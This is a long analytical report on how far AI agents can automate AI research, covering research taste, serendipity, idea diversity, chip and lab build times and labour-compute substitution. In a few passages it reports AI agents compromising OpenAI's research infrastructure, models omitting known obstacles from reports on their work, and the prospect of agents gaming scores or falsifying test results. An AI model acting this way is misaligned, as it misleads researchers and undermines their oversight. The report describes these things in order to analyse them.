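Those ideas came from a 2024 model, so the experiment can't show how good current systems are. It does show that expert reviewers can overrate an idea they have only seen on paper. A much newer model had a related weakness in biology. According to thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic had specialists work on research problems with Claude Mythos 5.2, and most of them said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Even so, Anthropic described the model as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", because it overestimated how new a small variation on existing work was. It may not make the same mistake in AI research, but a system that did would waste experiments on small variations.

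Agents can make up for poor judgement when they have a reliable score. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which a group of Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent. The agents ran for a combined 800 hours, roughly ten times the 80 or so hours that two people work in a normal week, and used about $18,000 of computing power.

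The agents formed their own hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. A fast, automatic score lets agents try many ideas and keep whatever works, so they have less need to predict what will work. They may also find ways to raise the score without solving the problem.

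Agents have done well on other fixed targets. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up the code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The exact speedup depends on how inefficient the original code is, so the comparison between models is more informative than the 52 itself. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues also reported in August 2026 that automated researchers did well on targets that people gave them.

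Results were worse when the task was an open research question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 with two questions from unpublished machine-learning research, so the agents could not remember the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and researchers may judge harshly any answer that differs from their own. Still, the agents already had a question and could do the engineering, so they lacked some of the judgement needed to turn a question into a convincing answer.

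### Deciding when to stop

Anthropic says people still have an advantage in this kind of judgement, such as picking important problems, telling reliable findings from unreliable ones, and recognising when a line of work is going nowhere. An agent whose task is to reach a given speed can easily tell when to stop, because it can measure the speed. Without such a measure, someone has to decide whether a disappointing result means the idea is wrong or the experiment was badly done.

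OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often people intervened in tasks that the company's researchers had given to agents. OpenAI used an AI classifier to examine the tasks and excluded those with an uncertain outcome. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Some of these interventions may have been small corrections rather than decisions to abandon an approach. Because the figure covers only successes, it misses cases in which an agent followed a bad idea to the end and failed.

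People at OpenAI make the larger decisions about when to stop, including which results to pursue and whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. In the summer of 2026, after agents compromised the company's research infrastructure, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks.

AI can influence which research questions people pursue without having the authority to choose them, because people increasingly rely on what agents tell them about experiments. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that two models it released in November 2026 were more likely than their predecessor to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A researcher who doesn't hear about an obstacle may continue a project she would otherwise have dropped. OpenAI also considers the more serious possibility that a model could deliberately alter test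 results or mislead researchers about an experiment, and so distort later decisions about what to build.

### Setting the goal

Companies' definitions of AI "leading" research or working as a "research intern" do not include setting the goals, though the terms can suggest it. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its aim of having an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities.

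Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent for the research that Claude leads likewise refers to carrying out tasks that people assign. In Anthropic's description of how its staff progress, a new employee fixes a specific fault, such as a broken export button. A more experienced employee gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows under heavy load, and works out the method. Only the most senior people decide what a team should build next quarter. Claude's "leading" is closest to the work of the more experienced employee, and Anthropic says a large gap remains between Claude and people in choosing goals.

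OpenAI's records of agent use are consistent with this. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six kinds of work using a scheme from Epoch AI: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Work in all six categories grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the text that agents produced. The amount of text is an imperfect measure of influence, because a one-sentence decision may redirect a whole team and lead to thousands of lines of code.

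In OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, the company rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement. It was the first model with that rating that OpenAI had released outside the company, and GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside it, fell short. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets its risk thresholds, defined High in April 2025 as help equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reserved the next level, Critical, for models that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI may have changed the wording since then, but its tests for Astra also concentrated on an engineer's work:

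- **Internal Research Debugging:** find out why an OpenAI research experiment failed, using its code and logs.
- **KernelGen 1P:** write a small program that does a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than a reference version does, with the same output.
- **NanoGPT:** reduce the time needed to train a small language model from scratch to a given accuracy.
- **PostTrainBench Lite:** improve a trained language model at a given task through further training, within a fixed limit on time and computing power.
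- **MLE-Bench Revised:** train a model on data from a machine-learning competition, and make predictions that OpenAI ranks against reference solutions.

OpenAI sets the goal in all five tests, so even a perfect score would not show that Astra can pick a worthwhile problem. The model does have to form hypotheses in the debugging test, and it has plenty of freedom over which experiments to run in the others. thezvi calls Astra's gain on NanoGPT a huge jump, and considers the tests adequate only alongside what OpenAI's staff have learned from using the model.

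Anthropic gives two reasons why this gap might not hold AI back for long. The first is that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart. Between them, researchers mostly make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Claude does well. The company also suggests that AI could acquire research taste the way it learned to explain jokes, after failing at it for some time.

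The first argument understates the importance of judgement, because someone still has to choose which of many small improvements to test. Anthropic says its employees now come up with far more ideas and projects than it can pursue, so it has more of these choices to make. At OpenAI, agents worked the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday by mid-August 2026, so each person also has more work to direct.

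Progress on the next-step test gives some support to Anthropic's view on learning taste. But a training method needs a signal of success, and for a research goal that signal may take years to arrive, whereas an explanation of a joke can be judged as soon as someone reads it.

Anthropic also argues that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never acquired good taste, because setting directions is only a single-digit percentage of the work. Under the task formula, if people do between 1 and 9 per cent of the work, research can reach at most 11 to 100 times its original speed. A laboratory could therefore speed up a great deal while people set every goal, but the acceleration could not continue indefinitely. METR criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

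### How instruments steer research

Instruments strongly influence these decisions, but people make them. X-ray crystallography works only on material that forms good crystals. John Kendrew's group published the first protein structure, that of myoglobin, in 1958. Many other proteins sit in cell membranes, where they let substances and signals through, and these are very hard to crystallise. The first detailed structure of one appeared only in 1985. For decades, biologists who wanted a structure had good reason to study something else, even though they didn't consider membrane proteins unimportant.

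The same thing happens in AI laboratories, where the apparatus is a model and the computers it runs on. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra in one group of training experiments fell by 59.2 per cent, but researchers expanded experiments on other models enough to replace about 85 per cent of the loss. AI labour also changes what people decide to do. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes for one class of software errors at Anthropic, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says such work would not otherwise have happened.

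Some machines were forming hypotheses and choosing experiments long before today's language models. *The Automation of Science* (Ross King and colleagues, 2009) describes Adam, a robotic laboratory that studied yeast. Biologists knew that certain enzymes existed in yeast but not which genes produced them. Adam's software proposed candidate genes, designed and ran experiments to test them, and interpreted the results, which the scientists then confirmed by hand. People had set the goal and supplied the background knowledge. Adam's discoveries were about yeast and did not improve Adam itself.

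Lenat's AM, the 1970s program that started well and then stalled, had a simple form of taste. It scored possible mathematical tasks by how interesting they were, worked on the highest-scoring one, and rediscovered concepts such as prime numbers. Lenat and John Seely Brown explained in 1984 that AM had benefited from a close fit between elementary mathematics and the programming language Lisp, in which small changes to a program often produced a meaningful concept. AM's early success was therefore weak evidence that its taste would work elsewhere, and the same caution applies to AI agents that have done well on problems where results are easy to score.

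Instruments and AI may still differ in whether they widen or narrow what scientists study. Jeffrey Furman and Florenta Teodoridis studied the effect of a cheap new instrument, the Microsoft Kinect, in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories* (2020). The Kinect was a motion sensor for a games console, released in 2010. Hobbyists soon adapted it for other uses, so researchers in computer science and electrical engineering no longer had to build their own motion-sensing systems. These researchers produced more ideas and moved into topics further from their earlier work, and the effect was stronger among those new to motion sensing.

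AI seems to have had the opposite effect on science as a whole. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as other scientists and received almost five times as many citations. But papers that used AI covered a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics than other papers. Hao, Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because AI works best where data are plentiful, so scientists who adopt it gather around the same established problems.

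The two findings can both be true, because the Kinect study followed how far individual researchers moved, while Hao and colleagues measured how widely a whole body of papers was spread. Many people can each move to a new topic and all end up on the same one. Hao and colleagues also compared people who chose to use AI with people who did not, and more ambitious scientists or better-funded fields may have adopted it first. The contraction they found was also small, at less than 5 per cent, and most of the tools involved were much simpler than today's agents.

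Language models could add to the narrowing if they suggest similar ideas to everyone. When Si and his colleagues had their model generate 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct. AI laboratories also have a strong incentive to give agents problems that can be scored automatically, since agents do best on those. The laboratories could then make rapid progress in training speed and benchmark results while neglecting questions that are harder to measure, even if people still set all the goals.

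## How much each advance depends on chance

The history of the instrument loop would be a poor guide to AI research if every advance in the loop depended on a lucky accident, because a laboratory can't plan accidents, while an AI company can deliberately test thousands of ideas. Some famous cases, such as Röntgen's discovery of X-rays, fit the claim that advances depend on luck, but the claim needs a clearer definition of luck.

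### Kinds of luck

Yaqub (2016), in *Serendipity*, sorted lucky discoveries into four types, using the archive of Robert Merton, a sociologist who began collecting such stories in the 1940s. The types depend on whether the researcher was working on a definite problem, and whether the discovery solved that problem or a different one.

| Type | What the researcher was doing | What the discovery solved | Example |
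|---|---|---|---|
| Walpolian | Working on a definite problem | A different problem | Eduard Buchner wanted proteins from bacteria and found that yeast extract ferments sugar without living cells |
| Mertonian | Working on a definite problem | The same problem, by an unexpected route | Charles Goodyear had long tried to make rubber withstand heat when he let rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove |
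| Bushian | Exploring without a definite problem | A problem that already existed | Constantin Fahlberg was studying the chemistry of sugar when he noticed a sweet taste on his hands, from saccharin |
| Stephanian | Exploring without a definite problem | A problem that arose later | Hans Christian Ørsted saw an electric current move a compass needle, years before the telegraph |

Horace Walpole, who coined the word "serendipity" in 1754, meant only discoveries of things people were "not in quest of". Merton thought this too narrow, because researchers also find answers to their own problems by chance. In a Mertonian discovery, chance affects how researchers find the answer and perhaps when, but they still solve the problem they were working on. A Walpolian discovery gives people something nobody was looking for, so the claim that advances in instruments depend on chance is strongest if most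 cycles of the feedback loop began with a discovery of this kind.

How a discovery is classified can depend on how far back its story starts. Goodyear's accident looks like aimless tinkering if the story starts that day, but like the end of a long search if it starts ten years earlier. The stories are also not very reliable. Merton suspected that many were exaggerated or legends, and Yaqub required only that his examples be plausible. Yaqub also chose cases that people had already called serendipitous, so they illustrate how luck works but not how common it is.

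### Two kinds of radio noise and a planned discovery

Radio astronomy began with a telephone company's search for the cause of static. In the early 1930s Karl Jansky, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, was studying interference with transatlantic radio calls. He built a rotating antenna and traced most of the static to thunderstorms, but a faint, steady hiss remained. The hiss peaked about four minutes earlier each day. The Earth turns once relative to the stars in 23 hours and 56 minutes, so the source had to be fixed among the stars, and in 1933 Jansky reported that the hiss came from the Milky Way.

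This was a Walpolian discovery, since Jansky was working on telephone calls and found a new way to study the sky. His job made the discovery more likely, though, because he had to account for every source of static, including the hiss. The next step involved little luck. Grote Reber, a radio engineer who had read Jansky's work, built a dish more than nine metres across in his garden in Illinois in 1937 to study the signal.

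Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson had a similar experience at Bell in 1964. They planned to measure faint radio waves from the Milky Way with a horn-shaped antenna that Bell had built for satellite communication. First they had to measure the antenna's own noise. They compared the sky with a reference source cooled by liquid helium and found excess noise equivalent to a temperature of about 3.5 degrees above absolute zero. It was the same in every direction and season. They suspected the equipment, and even cleared out the droppings of pigeons that had nested in the horn.

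Yaqub notes that Penzias and Wilson could make sense of the noise only after they contacted other physicists. Robert Dicke's group at Princeton University was already building a receiver to look for radiation left over from the hot early universe. George Gamow had predicted such radiation about two decades earlier, and in Yaqub's account the discovery was serendipitous only because Penzias and Wilson did not know of the prediction. Dicke's group detected the radiation within about a year. Chance therefore determined who found the cosmic microwave background first, but probably brought the discovery forward by only a few months.

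Physicists found the Higgs boson without this kind of luck. Peter Higgs and others proposed the theory behind the particle in 1964, and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, built the Large Hadron Collider largely to look for it. Two teams announced the discovery in 2012. The search for gravitational waves with the LIGO detectors was just as deliberate.

Only some advances with instruments depended on luck. In the X-ray chain, chance played a clear part in Röntgen's discovery and in the first sighting of synchrotron light, but physicists designed the synchrotron, the storage ring and the free-electron laser to do what they did.

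*Predictable serendipity* (2026) covers more than 750 major discoveries from all fields of science and finds reports of a serendipitous moment in about one in six. The true share could be higher, because scientists may leave luck out of their papers, or lower, because they may add it to their memoirs. The paper also argues that most of the surprises came soon after someone first used a powerful new tool, and that other researchers with the same tool could have made the same discoveries.

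A discovery can be lucky for the person who makes it even when the field as a whole was very likely to make it. Suppose 50 laboratories buy a new instrument, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing a certain effect within a year. The chance that at least one of them notices it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. When Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, many other physicists also had discharge tubes.

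Planning does not rule out surprises either. In *Unexpectedness in medical research* (2024), Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues compared more than 90,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health with the papers they led to. Even with similar topics merged, 58 per cent of the papers covered at least one topic that the grant did not. Grants from calls for research on a specific problem were slightly more likely to produce such papers than other grants. However, the study measures changes of topic, which can be deliberate.

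### The hardware lottery

Luck has also affected AI research, and much of it came from outside the field. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is deep learning. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had most of the necessary algorithms, including backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each connection in a network to reduce its errors. Yet most of the field did not accept deep networks as promising until decades later.

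Hooker blames the delay largely on hardware. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which takes a huge number of simple calculations that can run at the same time. The general-purpose processors of the period were poor at this because they worked through instructions in sequence and lost time moving data to and from memory. Graphics chips were much better at it because drawing video game images also takes many simple calculations at once. Researchers began using these chips to train neural networks in the 2000s. In 2012, a Google project used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

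The researchers who tried graphics chips were looking for faster computers, so their success was not itself an accident. They were lucky that people who wanted better games had already paid to develop the chips. X-ray scientists had benefited in the same way from accelerators that particle physicists built for their own work. Both loops have depended on outside inventions made for other purposes.

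It is hard to say how much the hardware mattered, because deep learning also needed large collections of data, and Hooker concedes that nobody can easily tell how an idea would have done on different machines. Her argument also applies today, because companies now design chips for the neural networks already in use. Her example is capsule networks, an unusual design for recognising images, which ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on specialised chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends the concern to language models. If chip designers optimise for Transformers, researchers may neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several steps.

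*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) is more optimistic, because researchers can write algorithms for new kinds of chip before those chips are common, which helps create a market for them. But an AI system that tests its ideas only on existing chips will tend to favour ideas that suit those chips, however many ideas it tries.

### Replacing luck with many trials

Automated search can make a rare success likely by trying often enough. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

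1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose that one idea in 10,000 leads to an important advance.

| Independent ideas tested | Chance of at least one advance |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,500 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

A research group that tests 100 ideas would need a great deal of luck to make an advance, but it would need very little if it could test 30,000. Testing that many is practical only if each test is quick. A laboratory that can run 100 experiments a month would take 25 years to run 30,000.

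Measuring partial progress can greatly reduce the number of attempts a search needs. Suppose an advance requires four changes, and a random attempt at each one succeeds one time in ten. Getting all four right at once takes 10,000 attempts on average. If a test shows whether each change helped before the search moves on to the next, the average is ten attempts per change, or 40 in all.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, searches for better algorithms. According to Google Cloud, it starts with a working program, and Google's Gemini language models propose changes to it. A separate program scores each new version, and AlphaEvolve selects versions to combine and change again. Later attempts therefore depend on the results of earlier ones, which helps as long as the score is a good guide to which versions are worth keeping.

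Some of the results were new to mathematics. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of them and improved on it in about 20 per cent.

Other results fed back into AI development. A better way to schedule jobs recovered on average 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up one piece of Gemini's training code by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. The task formula implies that this piece took up only about 5 per cent of the training time. Gemini also proposes AlphaEvolve's changes, so this is a real recursive improvement, but a very small one. Halving the training time would take about 69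 such savings, compounded.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a post on the system's first year, describes uses in many more fields. DigitalToday, a Korean news site, reports that AlphaEvolve helped cut errors in detecting DNA variants by 30 per cent and made molecular simulation models at the software company Schrödinger about four times as fast. These gains are much larger than the savings in training Gemini, but they do not directly improve AI. All the figures come from Google or its customers, who have little reason to publicise problems where the search found nothing.

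AlphaEvolve works on problems where a program can score an answer quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers on AI systems that improve themselves, found the strongest results where the check was most reliable. It ranks formal proof checkers highest and a model's opinion of its own work lowest. Without a reliable check, a search can produce thousands of ideas without identifying the successful one.

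### How many of the ideas are different

The calculation is also wrong if the ideas repeat one another. If 30,000 ideas are really 100 ideas in different words, the chance of an advance falls from 95 per cent to 1 per cent. In the experiment by Si and colleagues described earlier, only about 5 per cent of a language model's 4,000 ideas were distinct. At the same rate, 30,000 ideas would include 1,500 distinct ones, and the chance of an advance would be 14 per cent. That figure is probably still too high, because the share of repeats usually rises as a model produces more ideas on one topic.

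Checking each idea for novelty does not solve the problem. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a thousand ideas can each be new compared with the published literature and still follow a handful of templates. You can see the repetition only by comparing the ideas with one another.

Repetition may be worth accepting if the ideas are good enough. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared product ideas from people and language models by asking customers what they would buy. The AI ideas were better on average and about seven times as likely to rank among the best 10 per cent, but they were also more alike. When successes are rare, the chance of finding one is roughly the chance that each idea succeeds multiplied by the number of distinct ideas. Ideas that are seven times as likely to succeed would therefore make up for there being only a seventh as many distinct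 ones. This result may not apply to research, because many research ideas look good until someone tries them, whereas customers can judge a product idea from a description.

Giving the model different starting points seems to help. In a small pilot for *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, suggested one research direction to each of 24 researchers based on their own work. The suggestions fell into 22 distinct groups, with two matches among the 276 possible pairs. If the model had been drawing at random from a common pool, this would suggest a pool of only about 140 different ideas. Two matches are too few for a reliable estimate, and both were between researchers in the same subfield, so a wider range of researchers would probably have enlarged the pool. The pilot also illustrates that forcing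 more variety may produce suggestions that no longer suit the people who receive them. In the calculation, that would mean more distinct ideas but a lower p.

### Noticing what nobody asked about

Trying more ideas can replace luck in a Mertonian discovery, because the researchers already know what they are looking for. This does not automatically work for a Walpolian discovery, in which they find something they were not looking for. An AI agent told to reduce static in Jansky's receiver could have filtered out the hiss, received a perfect score and never found the radio waves from the Milky Way.

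People miss things for the same reason. *Your AI can't see gorillas* (2025) recounts an experiment by Itai Yanai and Martin Lercher in which students analysed data that formed a picture of a gorilla when plotted. Students with a specific hypothesis to test were much less likely to notice the gorilla than students who explored freely. The post also reports that chatbots did poorly on similar data, but those models are long out of date.

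*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) tested whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would report an unexpected object added to images. The model mentioned the object 96 per cent of the time when it could describe the image freely, but never when it had to count something else. It could evidently detect the object, but didn't report it when its instructions were about something else.

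Newer agents have a milder form of the problem. *BlindToChange* (2026) tested whether leading agents discover recent changes in the world that affect their answers. The agents almost always found a change when asked about it but often missed it when the request did not mention it. More reasoning helped, mainly because it led the agents to check whether the facts had changed.

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), Engländer hid complete solutions where agents would probably come across them. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents saw the solution in about 80 per cent of runs but used it in only 37 to 50 per cent. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, they saw it in more than 90 per cent of runs and used it in fewer than 7 per cent. Engländer blames a lack of curiosity. But an agent might notice the solution and leave it alone because using it looks like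 cheating, so the gap probably overstates how often agents fail to notice.

*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) turned 30 neuroscience papers into a game in which an agent proposes studies and receives their results, some of them false. Models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could be worse at catching the false results during the game than when Cui showed them each result separately and asked whether it was valid. Two things weaken this comparison. Many models did no better on the separate yes-or-no questions than they would have by guessing. And during the game, Cui counted a catch only if the agent immediately repeated the study, so an agent that rarely repeats studies would score badly even if it had doubts.

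Agents sometimes report problems that nobody asked them to look for. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes a self-improving research agent, gives several examples. In one run, agents reported that a program for checking their answers crashed because its author had left some fields blank. In another, an agent noticed that two files in a benchmark were identical. These are anecdotes, and there is no count of the problems the agents missed. A fault that stops a program is also easier to notice than a result that looks slightly odd.

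To make use of an odd result, a researcher has to notice it and then change plans. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* regularly made small adjustments to a failing approach but did not rethink it or start again. Penzias and Wilson also kept looking for faults in their antenna until they heard of an explanation from outside their group.

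An anomaly stands out only against an expectation, so one way to make agents better at noticing anomalies is to have them predict each result in advance. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026) argues that current agents mostly don't do this. In its example, an ordinary agent studying a new material thinks of many hypotheses and tests them in no particular order. A curious agent would predict what each experiment should show under each hypothesis, run the one that best distinguishes between them, and use the result to choose the next. The paper concedes that language models might already do some of this internally as they read new results.

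*AutoDiscovery* (2025) is a partial attempt at such a system. It directs its search by Bayesian surprise, a measure of how much a result changes the language model's beliefs. The measure agreed with human judgements 67 per cent of the time, so scientists may already know a result that scores high. Even an important result will score low if the model had no firm expectation about it.

No good study has yet tested whether current agents notice important anomalies in real AI research. *Assessing LLMs for Serendipity Discovery in Knowledge Graphs* (2025) presents a serendipity benchmark, but it covers surprising answers to questions about new uses for drugs. A better test would hide real anomalies in experimental results and give the same results to agents and experienced researchers without warning either group. It would also have to count false alarms, because an agent that questioned every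 result would catch every anomaly but waste most of its experiments checking normal results.

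## Building hardware versus changing software

Even when scientists know exactly what they are looking for, building the apparatus to find it can take decades. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) is a good case for studying what takes so long, because its aim hardly changed and luck played little part. In 1916 Albert Einstein predicted gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space. In 1972 Rainer Weiss, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a study of how to detect them with lasers, including the main sources of noise a detector would have to overcome. LIGO detected its first wave on 14 September 2015, 43 years after Weiss's study.

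### Where LIGO's 43 years went

Each LIGO detector splits a laser beam and sends it down two four-kilometre arms at right angles, with a mirror at the end of each to reflect it. A passing gravitational wave makes one arm longer than the other by the strength of the wave multiplied by the length of the arm. The first wave detected had a strength of about 10⁻²¹, so the difference was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, or 1/400 of the width of a proton. It would have been a hundred times smaller in the 40-metre prototype that physicists had built at the California Institute of Technology. They could use a prototype to improve the lasers and mirrors, but only a full-size detector had a real chance of finding a wave.

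| Period | Main activity | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1972–1994 | Design, prototypes and the search for money | 22 |
| 1994–2002 | Building two observatories and tuning the first detectors | 8 |
| 2002–2010 | Observing with the first detectors, which found nothing | 8 |
| 2010–2015 | Installing and tuning better detectors | 5 |

Weiss struggled at first to pay for even a small prototype. The US National Science Foundation approved the full project in 1990, although some astronomers objected that it was too expensive. Construction began in 1994.

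The team had planned from early on to put better detectors into the same buildings. At their best frequencies, the new detectors were three to five times as sensitive as the old ones. A wave weakens in proportion to the distance it has travelled, so they could detect sources three to five times as far away, which meant covering 27 to 125 times as much space. If the new detectors picked up one event a month on average, the old ones would have picked up one every two to ten years.

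Building, installing and tuning took only 13 of LIGO's 43 years. If perfect planning and instant funding had removed the whole period before 1994, LIGO would have needed 21 years, about half as long. If the team had also skipped the first detectors, it would have needed 13 years, which is 3.3 times as fast. Both estimates overstate the possible speedup, because the early years included work on prototypes, and the team learned how to run a full-size detector from the first ones.

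AI companies have so far raised money much faster than LIGO did, so LIGO's years before 1994 are a poor guide to AI research. Its 13 years of construction are more relevant, because construction would have taken that long however clever the physicists were.

### Copying a program and testing it

An engineer who improves a training program can copy it within minutes to every machine her company owns. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has improved both software and hardware. Its improved method for scheduling jobs was already running in Google's data centres when the company announced the system. AlphaEvolve had also simplified an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips, but that improvement had to wait for a future chip.

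Testing a change takes longer than copying it. An experiment on a small model may take hours, while training a full-size model takes weeks or months, and the small model's result can be wrong for the large one. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that tested Mixup, a method that blends pairs of training images, on image recognition networks. Mixup made a network with 5.8 million parameters (adjustable numbers) worse by 0.68 percentage points but improved one with 22 million by 0.77 points. The agent carried its old settings over to the larger network and rechecked them only when a person told it to.

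The second network also had to sort images into 100 classes rather than 10. The paper attributes Mixup's benefit to this difference, so the network's size may not have been the cause. Either way, the agent could not assume that a result from its first set of experiments would hold in the next.

### What AI software runs on

The most advanced AI chips depend on a machine that took almost as long to develop as LIGO. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography prints the finest patterns on a chip using light with a wavelength of only 13.5 nanometres. The machine makes the light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to use mirrors in a vacuum. In 1986, Hiroo Kinoshita and his colleagues at the Japanese telephone company NTT presented the first images made this way, using light from a synchrotron. Chipmakers began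 mass production with the method only around 2019, on machines from the Dutch company ASML, which is still the only supplier.

AI companies don't have to repeat those 33 years for each new chip, but they still face long waits. The table gives approximate times for the mid-2020s.

| Step | Rough time |
|---|---|
| Copy a change in training code to every machine | Minutes |
| Test it on a small model | Hours to days |
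| Test it on a full-size model | Weeks to months |
| Make more chips of an existing design | 4 to 6 months |
| Build a large data centre | 1 to 3 years |
| Design a new chip and bring it into production | 2 to 3 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | 3 to 5 years |

Companies sometimes beat these times. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI got the first part of its Colossus data centre running in about four months, but it used an existing factory building. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024. Getting electricity can take longer still. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical US power plant completed in 2023 had applied for its grid connection about five years earlier.

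Computing capacity can grow fast despite long waits, because companies can have many projects under way at once. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. But the waits keep companies from responding quickly to a sudden change. If AI suddenly made research labour a thousand times as plentiful, most of the compute available over the following year would come from orders that companies had already placed. Research labour would have grown far more than compute, and the pace of progress would depend on how well labour can replace compute.

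### How well labour can replace compute

Economists often describe this kind of replacement with the formula

Y = [aL^ρ + (1 − a)K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, L is research labour, K is experimental compute, and a is the weight on labour. The elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1/(1 − ρ). If L and K both start at 1, so does Y. In the next table, a is 0.5, K stays at 1 and only L increases.

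| Elasticity | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with 10,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | none |

If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power is 0.5, unlimited labour can at most double the pace of progress, because researchers soon run out of computers to test their ideas on. If it is 2, a hundred times the labour makes progress 30 times as fast, because researchers can make up for missing experiments by thinking harder about the ones they run.

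Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this formula to examine whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress through software alone. Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, was replying to Epoch AI. Epoch had cited an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing, which would limit software progress to about six times its present pace. Forethought reports that economists' estimates for other parts of the economy imply limits of between 2 and about 100 times the present pace.

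Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 implausible for AI research and doubts that it is even as low as 30. An unlimited supply of excellent researchers could run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early and optimise every part of the software, whereas a washing-machine factory has few comparable options. Forethought therefore puts the elasticity between 0.83 and 1. This range is a judgement based partly on conversations with AI researchers, and nobody has observed a laboratory with unlimited labour.

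The ceiling also depends heavily on *a*, which Forethought sets at 0.5 and treats as less important. When the elasticity is below 1, the ceiling is (1 − *a*)^(1/ρ). If a company spends its research budget efficiently, *a* is the share that goes on labour. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute takes about two-thirds of the money, so *a* would be about one-third. At an elasticity of 0.83, that lowers the ceiling from 32 to 7.6. This is below the level Forethought finds implausible, so either labour can replace compute more easily than an elasticity of 0.83 implies, or low ceilings are less implausible than Forethought thinks.

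### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity for AI research directly. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024, and looked at how these companies responded to prices. If a company minimises its costs,

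ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

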